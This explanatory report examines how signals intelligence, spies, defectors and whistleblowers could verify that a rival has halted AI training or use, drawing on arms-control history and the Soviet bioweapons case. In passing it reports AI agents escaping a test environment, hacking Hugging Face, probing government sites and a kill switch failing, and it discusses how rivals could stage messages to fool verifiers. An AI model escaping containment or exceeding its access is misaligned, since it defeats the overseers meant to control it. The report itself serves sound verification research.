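# Intelligence, insiders and whistleblowers as evidence that a rival has halted its AI

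## What does it mean to know that a rival's AI has stopped?

Large AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and whoever controls the chips can switch a system off, run it less, or stop work on its successor. Developers have done this after a model behaved dangerously, and governments have forced them to do it. Competing states might also agree to hold back together. Each would then worry that the other was carrying on in secret, because a state that stops alone falls behind and may face the same dangers anyway. Diplomats call the checking of such promises verification. They have practised it for decades in nuclear arms control but have barely begun to do so for AI.

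Devices on or beside AI chips may one day do much of the checking that a rival has stopped. For now, a suspicious government would rely on intercepted communications, spies, defectors, employees who report a breach, and citizens who notice something odd. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the rival is the state or company whose word it doubts. What these sources can show depends first on what the rival has promised.

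### Four claims under one word

A halt is a declaration that specified AI systems have been stopped or are being run less. The word covers at least four claims, and a rival can truthfully make one while the others are false.

"Public service off" means that customers can no longer reach the model, which anyone with an account can test in a minute. "Internal use off" means that the company's own staff, or the state behind it, have also stopped running the model, which nobody can test from outside. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, that checks on public products miss large private deployments, such as disinformation farms, cyber attacks and unsafe research. "Training stopped" means that the rival no longer uses its chips to build or improve models. Customers notice nothing,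 since they go on using the existing models. "Capacity reduced" means that the rival admits it still runs its systems, but says it does so with fewer chips or for fewer users. To check this, the verifier needs both a baseline and a current total.

Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules that states might one day agree on. In their version, a developer would not develop a model further or deploy it at large scale while it posed unmanageable security risks. Baker and colleagues say that further development would produce a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history, and that further deployment would produce new output from the risky model. A breach would therefore create evidence, though all of it may be inside the rival's own buildings.

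How hard a halt is to confirm also depends on the scale of the computing. The paper deals only with large-scale computing, which it defines as an amount of work that thousands of high-end chips could do over several months. A bigger cluster gets through the same work much faster. What 5,000 chips do in three months, 100,000 chips do in about four and a half days, and the largest developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A breach of a training halt could therefore be over within a week. Small-scale use is hard to detect because a handful of people can run one copy of a finished model, and Baker and colleagues doubt that checks based on people would catch them. A rival's claim that nobody is using its model at all is probably the one that human sources can do least to confirm.

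### Why "nothing is running" is the harder claim

Suppose a rival with twenty data centres declares that it has stopped all training. If an engineer at one of them hands over a genuine, dated record of a training job from last night, that alone proves the declaration false. If the engineer instead reports that the machines are idle, the verifier has learned about only one site on one night. To confirm the full claim, the verifier also needs evidence that the other nineteen sites are idle and that there is no twenty-first. It will need new evidence next week too, because the halt has to last.

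Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into parts that fit this problem well. The verifier must establish that the computing the rival admits to is what the rival says it is, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. A rival bent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole check is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch nine in ten violations at known sites but only three in ten at hidden ones, its chance of catching a careful cheat is three in ten. Baker and colleagues add that even this may overstate the verifier's chances, since a rival could combine small violations across several routes.

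A single report can disprove a claimed halt, but only if it is sound, and even a sincere witness can misread what they see. If the rival has openly kept its public service going, a hall full of hot, humming machines does not show that training has continued, because serving customers heats the same chips. If the rival promised only to reduce capacity, a report that machines are running does not show that it broke the promise. The verifier would have to add up many such reports, so one witness would no longer be enough.

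A verifier can partly get around the need for witnesses by treating a rival's refusal of agreed checks as a breach in itself. Inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation have long presumed that such a refusal points to a real violation. That presumption lets the verifier act without a witness, but only if the rival has already accepted some checks.

### The kinds of source

Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as a call between two managers about restarting a job. Cyber intelligence is information obtained by hacking into the rival's computers, where a verifier might in principle read the machines' own records. Both are part of the older practice of watching from a distance with a state's own tools. Arms-control treaties call these tools, which include satellites, national technical means.

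Human intelligence comes from people. Recruited agents keep their jobs and report in secret. A defector leaves the rival's side and shares inside knowledge with the other, but that knowledge starts to go out of date on departure. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation to someone able to act on it, such as a domestic regulator or a foreign inspector. Staff interviewed by a verifier may not want to reveal anything, but they can give a violation away by accident through inconsistent answers or an unconvincing lie. Citizens have no inside position, but they live near the rival's AI facilities, work for the suppliers and use the services. Societal verification means checking an agreement by combining reports from citizens, professionals and staff.

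These sources differ most in whether they need the rival's consent. A verifier can intercept communications, hack systems and recruit insiders without permission, but needs it to hold formal interviews. A whistleblower can act alone, though Baker and colleagues think that the most important practices, such as regular private meetings between staff and the verifier, need the rival's cooperation. In a unilateral halt, where a company or state simply announces that it has stopped, no agreement requires it to produce anyone for questioning, so outsiders have to rely on spying, leaks and whatever the public can see.

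### Six layers, three of them made of people

Baker and colleagues arrange the possible checks on AI into what they call six layers of verification. They mean six largely independent ways of confirming compliance, each of which could do the job alone if fully built. Three of the layers are technical:

- security features inside the chips, which would log what the chips do
- network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses
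- analog sensors, which would measure quantities such as power draw and check that the declared work adds up

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence activities. All three rely on the fact that large groups find it hard to keep secrets. AI developers need hundreds of staff for a major model, and any of them could leak information.

The paper lists simplicity, precedent and readiness as the advantages of whistleblower programmes. The drawback is that nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Interviews are also simple and have precedents, but accomplices may lie well. A state may be able to gather intelligence alone, but Baker and colleagues note that this is more adversarial, that its effectiveness is just as unclear, and that third parties find it harder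 to check. A small state in an agreement between great powers might have to trust one of them to watch the other. There is some precedent for relying on states in this way, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

The strongest argument for the human layers is that they could be ready sooner. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas a government could set up interviews or a reporting channel at short notice. The human layers also help protect the technical ones, because a rival that wants to fool a sensor needs people to design and install the trick, and those people could reveal it. Similarly, a rival that put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites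 might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such construction, and the firm's employees could report it.

The independence of the human layers from one another is more doubtful. A rival that confines a secret programme to a few well-vetted, closely watched people weakens all three at once, because there are fewer possible whistleblowers, fewer people with anything to betray in an interview, and fewer targets for recruitment. Interception and hacking suffer less, though a small group also sends fewer messages. It seems safer to count the human layers as somewhere between one check and three. The paper's judgements also come from published literature and 18 expert interviews, and no one has tested the layers against a real AI programme. The paper also warns that automation could shrink the workforce on which the human layers depend, though people would probably remain as leaders,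 as overseers and in the data centres. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring automated engineers to report violations. They concede that humans could remove that behaviour, although those humans would then be witnesses.

### Who inside would know

The paper sorts employees by the kind of violation they could reveal, but sorting them by what their work lets them see is more useful for a halt. Baker and colleagues name most of the jobs below, while the limits on what each person can see are inferences from the job.

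| Who | What they could truthfully attest | What they would usually not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operations engineers who run a computing cluster | Which jobs ran on their cluster, when the jobs stopped, whether any restarted | The state of other clusters, or the true purpose of a mislabelled job |
| AI researchers and engineers | That their own training run ended, and whether they can still use the model at work | What a separate team is doing |
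| Data-centre maintenance, security and construction staff | Whether machines draw power and need cooling, who comes and goes, whether new halls are opening | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | What they delivered, where, and whether orders fell after the halt | What the buyer runs on the equipment |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Payments for sites or rented computing that the rival never declared | The technical use of what they paid for |
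| Managers and executives | What they ordered, and which projects they exempted | Whether every site obeyed |
| Government officials | Whether the state decided to comply or to cheat | The actual condition of the machines |
| Engineers assigned to defeat monitoring | That a deception exists, and how it works | How far the programme behind it extends |

No single row covers a complete halt. The people closest to the machines see only one site, while those with the widest view know mostly what they ordered and what others told them. To build a positive case, a verifier would want to combine accounts from a manager who can state the scope of the order, operations staff at each site who can say it took effect, and someone in finance who knows of no other site.

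A broken halt is also harder to detect than a secret building programme. Baker and colleagues list seven groups of employees who might know about a hidden data centre, from construction crews to procurement staff, but only four who might know about undeclared work in a known one. A rival can break a training halt by continuing what it was already running, without building anything or ordering chips, so most of the outside trades that might have noticed something are never involved.

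Compartmentation, the practice of limiting each person's knowledge of a project to what their task requires, leaves even fewer people who would know whether a rival has halted. This also hurts honest rivals, because a company that keeps its teams apart for ordinary security reasons will have few employees who can vouch for a halt across the whole firm, even if the halt is real. One remedy in the paper is to let staff compare the rival's declarations with what they know of their own work, so that an employee who has never heard of a violation could still notice that a figure is wrong.

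New management tools may let some employees see more of a developer's AI work. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system called Control Room, introduced on 9 November 2026, which the company describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Where a developer can follow its workloads from one place, the staff who run that system would be far better witnesses to a halt than any site engineer, though only for the workloads the system tracks.

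### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already paused once that summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The pause was well publicised but only partial. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had covered some aspects of training for two weeks. After that, the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, remained on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

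The second began with an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reported that the first automatic alarm came within 15 minutes of the incident and that human reviewers were alerted three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it had "subsequently decided to pause" all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any running of those models with tools.

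In that wording, OpenAI described a fairly exact halt. It had stopped training its strongest models and stopped using them internally with tools. The statement did not cover weaker models or the use of the strongest ones without tools. Public service continued, and 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and the paid interface for programmers ran as normal. Customers would have noticed no difference and OpenAI's data centres were still serving the public, so outsiders had little to go on except the company's word.

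Inside OpenAI, the reviewers who received the alert knew within minutes that something had gone wrong. Engineers on the affected run knew that it had stopped, and those on other frontier projects would have known whether the wider order had reached them. The public heard on 25 September, five days after the incident, and even then it was unclear when the pause had begun. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision to halt development just hours after another disclosure that the company made on 25 September. The company report, as summarised by IANS, dated the incident to 20 September. The two dates are consistent if the single run stopped first and the general pause came later, which is how the quoted passage reads. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried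 by KSL, dates the incident to 2 September, perhaps by mistake.

The end of the pause is more instructive, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 28 days, OpenAI's public announcement was that training was paused, but it was paused for only about the first six. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart at once, so the delay was not a violation. Under an agreement to halt training, though, those 22 days would count as detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the verifier learning of it. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have finished the four-and-a-half-day job described above nearly five times.

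An order to stop an AI may also fail. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) included the claim that a kill switch had failed. An executive's honest testimony about giving the order would therefore not prove that the AI had stopped.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stopped public access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* reported that the company complied by cutting off every customer, including Americans, and left its other models running.

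In this case, outsiders could see a great deal. Any customer could confirm that the public service was off by trying to use the withdrawn models, and could check again every day until it came back. The return was just as visible. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* traced the first news to a Reuters report of 30 June, which was based on a person familiar with the decision. Anthropic confirmed it within hours, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, customers were back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. The insider's leak gave the public a few hours' notice of a return that every user was about to see.

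None of this bears on internal use or training. DW and the other outlets described the order as concerning access by foreign nationals, and their coverage left open whether American employees kept using the two models or whether work on their successors continued. The American employees would have known, but their foreign colleagues could have attested only to losing their own access. Commerce Department officials knew the terms they had set and the security commitments Anthropic gave in return, but they could not tell from those alone what ran on the company's chips.

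DW reported that in the same period Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which was a reduction rather than a stop. A member of the public who was refused access to GPT-5.6 would have had the same experience as an Anthropic customer locked out of Fable 5, and could not have told from it whether the model was off or still serving others.

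## What can intercepted communications show?

People without access to a model cannot tell whether it is off, but a foreign government may be able to intercept the communications of those who run it. A halt at a large developer generates many such communications, whether it covers public service, internal use or training. Executives give the order, engineers confirm it, lawyers ask what it covers, and suppliers ask about future deliveries. To intercept any of this, an agency needs to know where to listen. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives intelligence agencies two tasks in policing a ban on AI research. They would use interception, human sources and financial records of chip rentals or hiring to watch organisations that clearly have the means to break the ban, and they would search for secret projects that nobody has identified. Scher considers AI research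 harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. If a rival declares a halt, the verifier knows whom to watch, but the rival may also own an undeclared site.

### Messages, traffic and computer records

If a verifier intercepts an executive's order to end every training run at midnight, the order is good evidence of what the executive wanted at that moment. It doesn't show whether the engineers obeyed, whether the list of runs was complete, or whether someone reversed the order by phone the next morning. Replies from the sites would help. An engineer who complains to a friend about losing three weeks of work has less reason than the executive to stage a message for outsiders.

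Apparent evidence of cheating can be ambiguous too. Officials who discuss keeping a data centre off a list may be hiding it from the verifier, from thieves or from a competitor, or they may be proposing an idea that their superiors later reject. If the halt covers only training, a message that a cluster is busy may just mean that it is serving customers.

An agency that cannot read messages may still see who contacts whom, how often, and how much data moves. Intelligence services call this traffic analysis. If the staff of a training cluster keep exchanging messages at the usual rate after the declared halt, something there still needs their attention, though it could be repairs. If the messages stop, the staff may have stopped work or moved to another channel.

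Traffic in and out of a data centre is better evidence of whether it is serving customers than of whether it is training a model. Serving customers brings questions in and sends answers out. In training, the heaviest traffic usually runs between chips on the same site, where a distant listener cannot pick it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that training with the methods of 2025 needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. A rival that splits a training run among several sites has to send some of that traffic between them, which gives an agency more to intercept. Traffic is harder to interpret at sites with mixed uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres apart from sensitive military installations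 and other computing, because sharing a site would make monitoring harder.

Access to the rival's own computers could settle more questions. The rival would struggle to explain a saved copy of a model dated after training supposedly ended, and records of who used a model could help show whether it was being used internally. Scher observes that researchers often leave written evidence because they benefit from recording their ideas and experiments. But the verifier sees only the computers it has reached. The rival's administrators can alter records or keep the real ones elsewhere, and the rival could be running jobs on another network even if the queue on this one is empty.

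Small projects may escape all three methods. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The H100 is a standard Nvidia chip for data centres, and a few people could share eight of them without sending a message outside the room. However, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs bigger experiments. These require more machines and staff and generate more messages, although automation may reduce both the staff and the messages.

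### Codes, closed networks and staged messages

Encryption hides a message's contents but usually not the fact that someone sent it. When the encryption is good, an agency has to rely on traffic patterns, which are weaker evidence than the contents would be. A network with no outside connection is even harder to monitor, because a distant agency can't listen to it or easily enter it. The people who use that network still leave some traces when they travel, buy equipment and call home, but these will rarely show whether a particular training run has ended.

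A rival that suspects eavesdropping could send a convincing shutdown order over a channel it expects the verifier to hear, then cancel the order in person. A verifier might also pick up false material meant for someone else. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that US agencies help AI companies "track and mislead" industrial spies, which could also mislead a foreign agency trying to check whether one of those companies had halted training.

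Intercepts are weaker evidence that a rival has stopped than that it is cheating, because conversations can be staged and a rival has an obvious motive to fake compliance but seldom has one to fake a violation. Intercepts can still support a finding that a rival stopped, as they did in the 2007 American estimate on Iran's nuclear weapons work. But a verifier would want them to agree with something harder to fake than an email, such as a lasting fall in power use.

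### The treaty right to watch

Governments have spied on one another's weapons without any treaty, but since 1972 some of them have also promised to put up with part of it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against nuclear missiles, contains three linked duties in Article XII:

- Each side uses its national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
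- Neither side interferes with the other's means when the other uses them in that way.
- Neither side uses deliberate concealment measures that impede this checking.

The last duty did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so. The treaty also set up a joint commission where the two governments could discuss ambiguous situations and cases of unintended interference.

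A companion agreement on offensive missiles, which the National Academies reproduce, used the same wording as these clauses on non-interference and concealment. Scher and colleagues trace similar language through the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1996 ban on nuclear tests and the 2010 New START treaty. But the promises last only as long as the treaties that contain them. The Federation of American Scientists records that the United States' withdrawal from the 1972 treaty took effect on 13 June 2002.

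Countries could monitor early nuclear arms treaties from a distance because the treaties limited things that satellites could count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that under some of these treaties the two powers relied only on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's ready-to-use weapons. Later treaties added declarations and on-site inspections. Missile silos are fixed in place and recognisable from the air, but a data centre that has stopped training AI may look the same as one that is still training it.

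Scher and colleagues copy the three duties almost word for word into Article X of their draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence. The draft encourages members to watch countries outside the coalition but does not require it. It creates a central office to receive intelligence from members, and it lets the United States and China each check compliance independently, with unfiltered access to everything the agreement's technical body learns. They concede in the accompanying commentary that national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation, and that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities. These limits are part of the case for the draft's whistleblower protections and challenge inspections.

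Article X drops the old exception for current practices, so a strict reader could treat long-standing security habits as concealment. The commentary describes national technical means as satellite images, signals collection and other remote sensing, which leaves it unclear whether hacking would also be protected. A company or state that voluntarily announces a halt has accepted none of Article X's duties, so it is free to conceal its activities.

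### The dispute over coded missile tests

The United States and the Soviet Union discovered how hard it is to define concealment when they argued over missile tests. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), telemetry usually ran over 40 to 60 channels, and each side listened to the other's. It was one of the United States' few detailed sources on Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union had been encoding some channels since the mid-1970s. American negotiators wanted to limit this, but for several years they had orders not to mention it because doing so might reveal what their agencies could intercept. A Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up.

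The question became urgent while the United States and the Soviet Union were finishing *SALT II* (1979), a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the Soviets used a complex code to hide data from their warheads in tests over the Pacific in July 1978. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised this with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that December. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported that Gromyko did not contradict his statement that the encoding seen on 29 July would impede verification. Another encoded test in December led Washington to send Moscow a warning, which *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* described as unusual.

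The final text let each side transmit test data however it liked, including in code, but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this impeded checks on compliance. It did not specify how much encoding was too much. American negotiators admitted at the time that this was a "judgment call", according to The Washington Post. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, wrote that the rule was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encode, and because a more exact rule would have forced the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities. If the United States had listed the channels that had to stay open, the Soviet Union would have learned which ones American analysts depended on.

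Soviet encoding rose sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, who had led the American negotiators at the end of the talks, told The Washington Post that in his subjective view this happened because the United States had made clear it would not ratify SALT II. In a report to Congress, the Reagan administration (1984) found that the encoding violated the treaty. Moscow replied that the encoding was within the rules and asked for more specific charges, which Washington could hardly give without exposing its methods. Outside government, FAS's *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that the Soviets were exploiting loopholes and ambiguities. The joint commission might have worked out a standard, but Miller reported that Moscow refused to discuss it there while the treaty was unratified.

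The encoding also made it harder to settle whether the Soviet SS-25 missile broke the treaty. Each side was allowed one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if certain measurements differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent. The United States said that the SS-25 could carry 50 percent more than the old SS-13 and was therefore a forbidden second new type. The Soviets called it a modernised SS-13 and said that the Americans had the figures for both missiles wrong. The American estimates rested partly on intercepted telemetry, and officials told The Washington Post that the Soviets encoded the SS-25's tests more heavily than any others. In 1986 President Reagan cited continuing Soviet noncompliance when he decided to exceed the treaty's limits.

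A ban on codes alone would not have solved the problem. Robinson's *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported that the Soviet Union was developing a way to record test data on board a missile and drop the tape by parachute, which would leave no signal to intercept. Under the START treaty of 1991, the two powers agreed to share almost all their test data. The State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* provided for each side to hand over recordings within 50 days of a flight. Scher and colleagues add that each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting details the other needed to read them.

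The SALT II rule would work poorly for a halt. Missile engineers could transmit without encryption and risk little beyond the missile's secrets, whereas an AI company encrypts its traffic to protect customers, staff and models from criminals as well as states. Almost all of that encryption impedes foreign interception, though that is almost never its purpose. It might be more useful to look for changes in a company's practices. A company that moves its cluster operations to a new closed network in the week it declares a halt to training has more to explain than one that has always worked that way. The START approach would go further and require the rival to hand over job records in a form the verifier could read. However, fifty days would be far too long to wait for records of a training run that 100,000 chips can finish in under a week, and the verifier would still have to check that the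 records were complete.

### Checking and stealing look alike

An agency that breaks into a developer's computers to check whether training has stopped would want access to the systems that schedule jobs, the storage that holds saved models and the accounts of the people in charge. A thief would want much the same access. They differ in what they copy and what they do afterwards, and the developer may not find out about either.

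IFP urges American agencies to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and laboratory computer systems. This would serve several purposes at once, including warning of dangerous AI development, spotting evasion of chip export controls and finding out where developers are flouting commitments on managing risk. The same recommendation calls for American AI companies to strengthen their defences against foreign spies. Both measures are reasonable from Washington's side, but a Chinese laboratory that discovered an intrusion would have little reason to believe that the agency was only checking whether it had kept its commitments.

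A rival that has halted both training and internal use may be especially wary of spying. Its finished models are still in storage, and anyone who copies them can run them while the rival keeps its word. It would sensibly tighten security, but that would also keep an honest verifier from seeing what it is doing, and might look like concealment. The rival would also have to worry about sabotage, since access gained for checking would be useful for that too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes cyber operations to sabotage AI development among the last-resort measures members could take against a serious violator.

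Baker and colleagues advise against authorising an international body to spy, because this would expose states to new intelligence risks, whereas national espionage already happens. They do suggest that rivals may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith in tasks such as conducting interviews and handling equipment. Covert entry seems best kept for finding a suspect site, which can then be inspected openly, because a verifier that relies on hacking for routine assurance gives the rival a new reason to distrust it each time it is caught.

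### Where interception stands in late 2026

Espionage around AI is already part of relations between the United States and China. The News International's *Chinese hackers impersonate US official to gather intelligence on AI policy* (2026) described a campaign that the security company Proofpoint attributed to hackers aligned with the Chinese government. They posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, to steal passwords from fewer than ten people, including experts on AI regulation, national strategy and export controls. The two governments had announced plans for a channel to report AI incidents to each other at a summit in Washington a week before the report appeared.

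A foreign government could learn from policy experts' emails and plans whether Washington meant to propose or keep a halt, but it would learn almost nothing about what ran on a company's chips. For that, its spies would need to target the companies themselves. IFP expects that as AI research becomes more automated, model weights, the files containing a trained model, will become more valuable to intelligence services, rival companies and AI agents seeking to improve themselves. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that discovers a break-in can no longer assume that a person directed it.

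AI is also changing hacking. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June that such models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reported that by mid-September known software flaws had reached record numbers, but attacks had not risen in proportion. More flaws give an agency more ways into a rival's computers, but the rival can use the same tools to find and fix them, and a leading AI developer is better equipped than most to do so.

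Encryption is also changing, because future quantum computers could break some of the codes that now protect the internet. The United States has published standards for post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist these computers. The US National Security Agency requires the most sensitive American networks to adopt such codes, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has set 2035 as the target for completing the switch.

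If an agency found a practical way to break the older codes before a rival had replaced them, it could read some of the rival's traffic for a time. It might also read older traffic that it had recorded, and so learn months later whether a past promise to stop training was genuine. Nothing public shows that any agency can do this. The possibility gives governments and laboratories a reason to change their codes early, and some may move their most sensitive orders off ordinary networks in the meantime. Reading intercepted messages could therefore become easier for a while and then harder than it is now. New codes do little to hide who contacts whom, so that pattern would stay about as visible as it is today.

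## What can spies and defectors report?

After a rival declares a halt to training, intercepted traffic may show that its engineers are still busy. Someone who works with them could say whether they are repairing machines or secretly training a model. That person might also know about an order that an executive gave in person, or a data centre that the rival did not declare.

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, gives three examples of what human sources can reach when technical tools fail: data on computers with no outside connection, the intentions of foreign leaders, and the workings of AI "off-switches". Developers would want to hide an off-switch from the AI it controls, so there might be little about it on any network. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs agents), wrote the article for the CIA's own journal. SCSP, an American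 think tank, argues similarly in *The Digital Case Officer* that machines are good at watching what a rival does, but only people can reliably find out what it intends.

Intentions matter because idle chips can be restarted within hours. A source who knows that the rival's leaders plan to resume training in the spring can give a warning that satellite images of a quiet data centre cannot. Plans can change, though, so the warning may turn out to be wrong.

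### How agencies judge a source

Suppose an engineer tells a foreign agency that her company has secretly resumed training. The agency would want to know how she found out. If she saw the job running on a cluster she manages, she has direct access. If a colleague mentioned it over lunch, the agency is relying on the colleague, whom it has never met.

The agency would also ask why she is talking. Intelligence officers traditionally sort motives into money, ideology, compromise (usually blackmail) and ego. Each motive suggests how a report might go wrong, though none makes it false. An agent paid for information has a reason to keep supplying it after losing access. Mulligan adds that agents may invent material because they fear being dropped, or because they now work for the service they were supposed to spy on.

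Comparing a source's earlier reports with what later proved true can help an intelligence agency judge whether to trust the source. But a new source has no record, and a rival can give a double agent a good one by letting the agent hand over genuine but harmless secrets.

Corroboration means finding independent evidence that agrees, such as a jump in the site's power use on the night the engineer named. Two engineers who heard the same rumour are little better than one. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American intelligence agencies gave great weight to an Iraqi defector who invented his story of mobile germ laboratories.

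As with intercepts, a report that training has stopped needs more checking than a report of cheating, because a double agent would want the verifier to believe that the rival had stopped.

### What the West suspected about Soviet germ weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the best-known case of insiders exposing a large violation when technical collection had found only hints of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in March 1975, banned states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but at about the same time the Soviet Union chose to expand. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the start of a second generation of weapons based on genetic engineering to around 1972. According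 to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production sites worked on the weapons under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities. Many of the supposedly civilian sites belonged to an organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American analysts did not know where to look in their satellite images and intercepts from that spring until newspapers reported the outbreak. When they looked again, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

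Christopher Davis served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled that by the mid-to-late 1980s British analysts firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret weapons programme. Academics were sceptical, and governments wanted to be very sure before making such a serious accusation. The analysts had what Davis called "quite a lot of the bones", but little detail about the weapons themselves.

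### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked Britain for asylum in late October 1989 while visiting France. Over the following months he described a network that had operated without a break since the early 1970s. Davis was most alarmed to learn that part of the programme was strategic, meaning it could alter the outcome of a whole war. That part included plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and which the Soviet Union could have used against large civilian populations. Pasechnik also described efforts, labelled "super plague", to make germs better weapons, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics.

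As an institute director, Pasechnik had excellent access, and his account fitted what the British already knew. Even so, the American and British governments took more than six months to confront Moscow. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, used internal Soviet papers to reconstruct what followed. Their ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. That summer Soviet officials included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" in talking points they drafted for their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

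In January 1991, after long negotiations, a small American and British team spent two weeks inspecting four sites. Davis, who was on the team, said the hosts had cleaned everything, used up time with speeches and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors entered a dark steel test chamber, and the hosts told them the light was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and would not let go for some minutes. The chamber's inner door was heavily dented, as it might be after explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had hammered it to make it fit. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, the hosts denied having any smallpox. They then kept the visitors in a room for about an hour, and Davis assumed they were telephoning their superiors to ask how to answer. The team left more suspicious than before, but it had found no weapon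 and the hosts had not confessed.

Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, told British leaders that the programme had continued. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States later that year. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he described his 17 years in the organisation and wrote that he had given American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. His track record was mixed, since in 1990 he had given the Soviet Foreign Ministry Biopreparat's false answer to the Western protest. But he and Pasechnik had defected three years apart, to different countries, and their accounts agreed in outline. That agreement, together with the visits and Yeltsin's admission, left little doubt about their main claim.

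A defector who is right about a programme can still be wrong about one of its weapons, and some details remained in dispute. Alibek later wrote of a project to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with germs, but this was not in his original debriefings. American intelligence did not believe that the weapon existed, while Davis described putting live germs on such missiles as a real Soviet achievement.

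The detection lag, measured from March 1975, was about four years if the suspicions over Sverdlovsk count as detection, and more than fourteen if only Pasechnik's account does. Governments then needed another fifteen months to get inspectors to the sites, and about a year more to obtain an admission. Britain kept its source secret for some time. The Spectator (1993) wrote in January of that year that the British press had never before mentioned Pasechnik's name.

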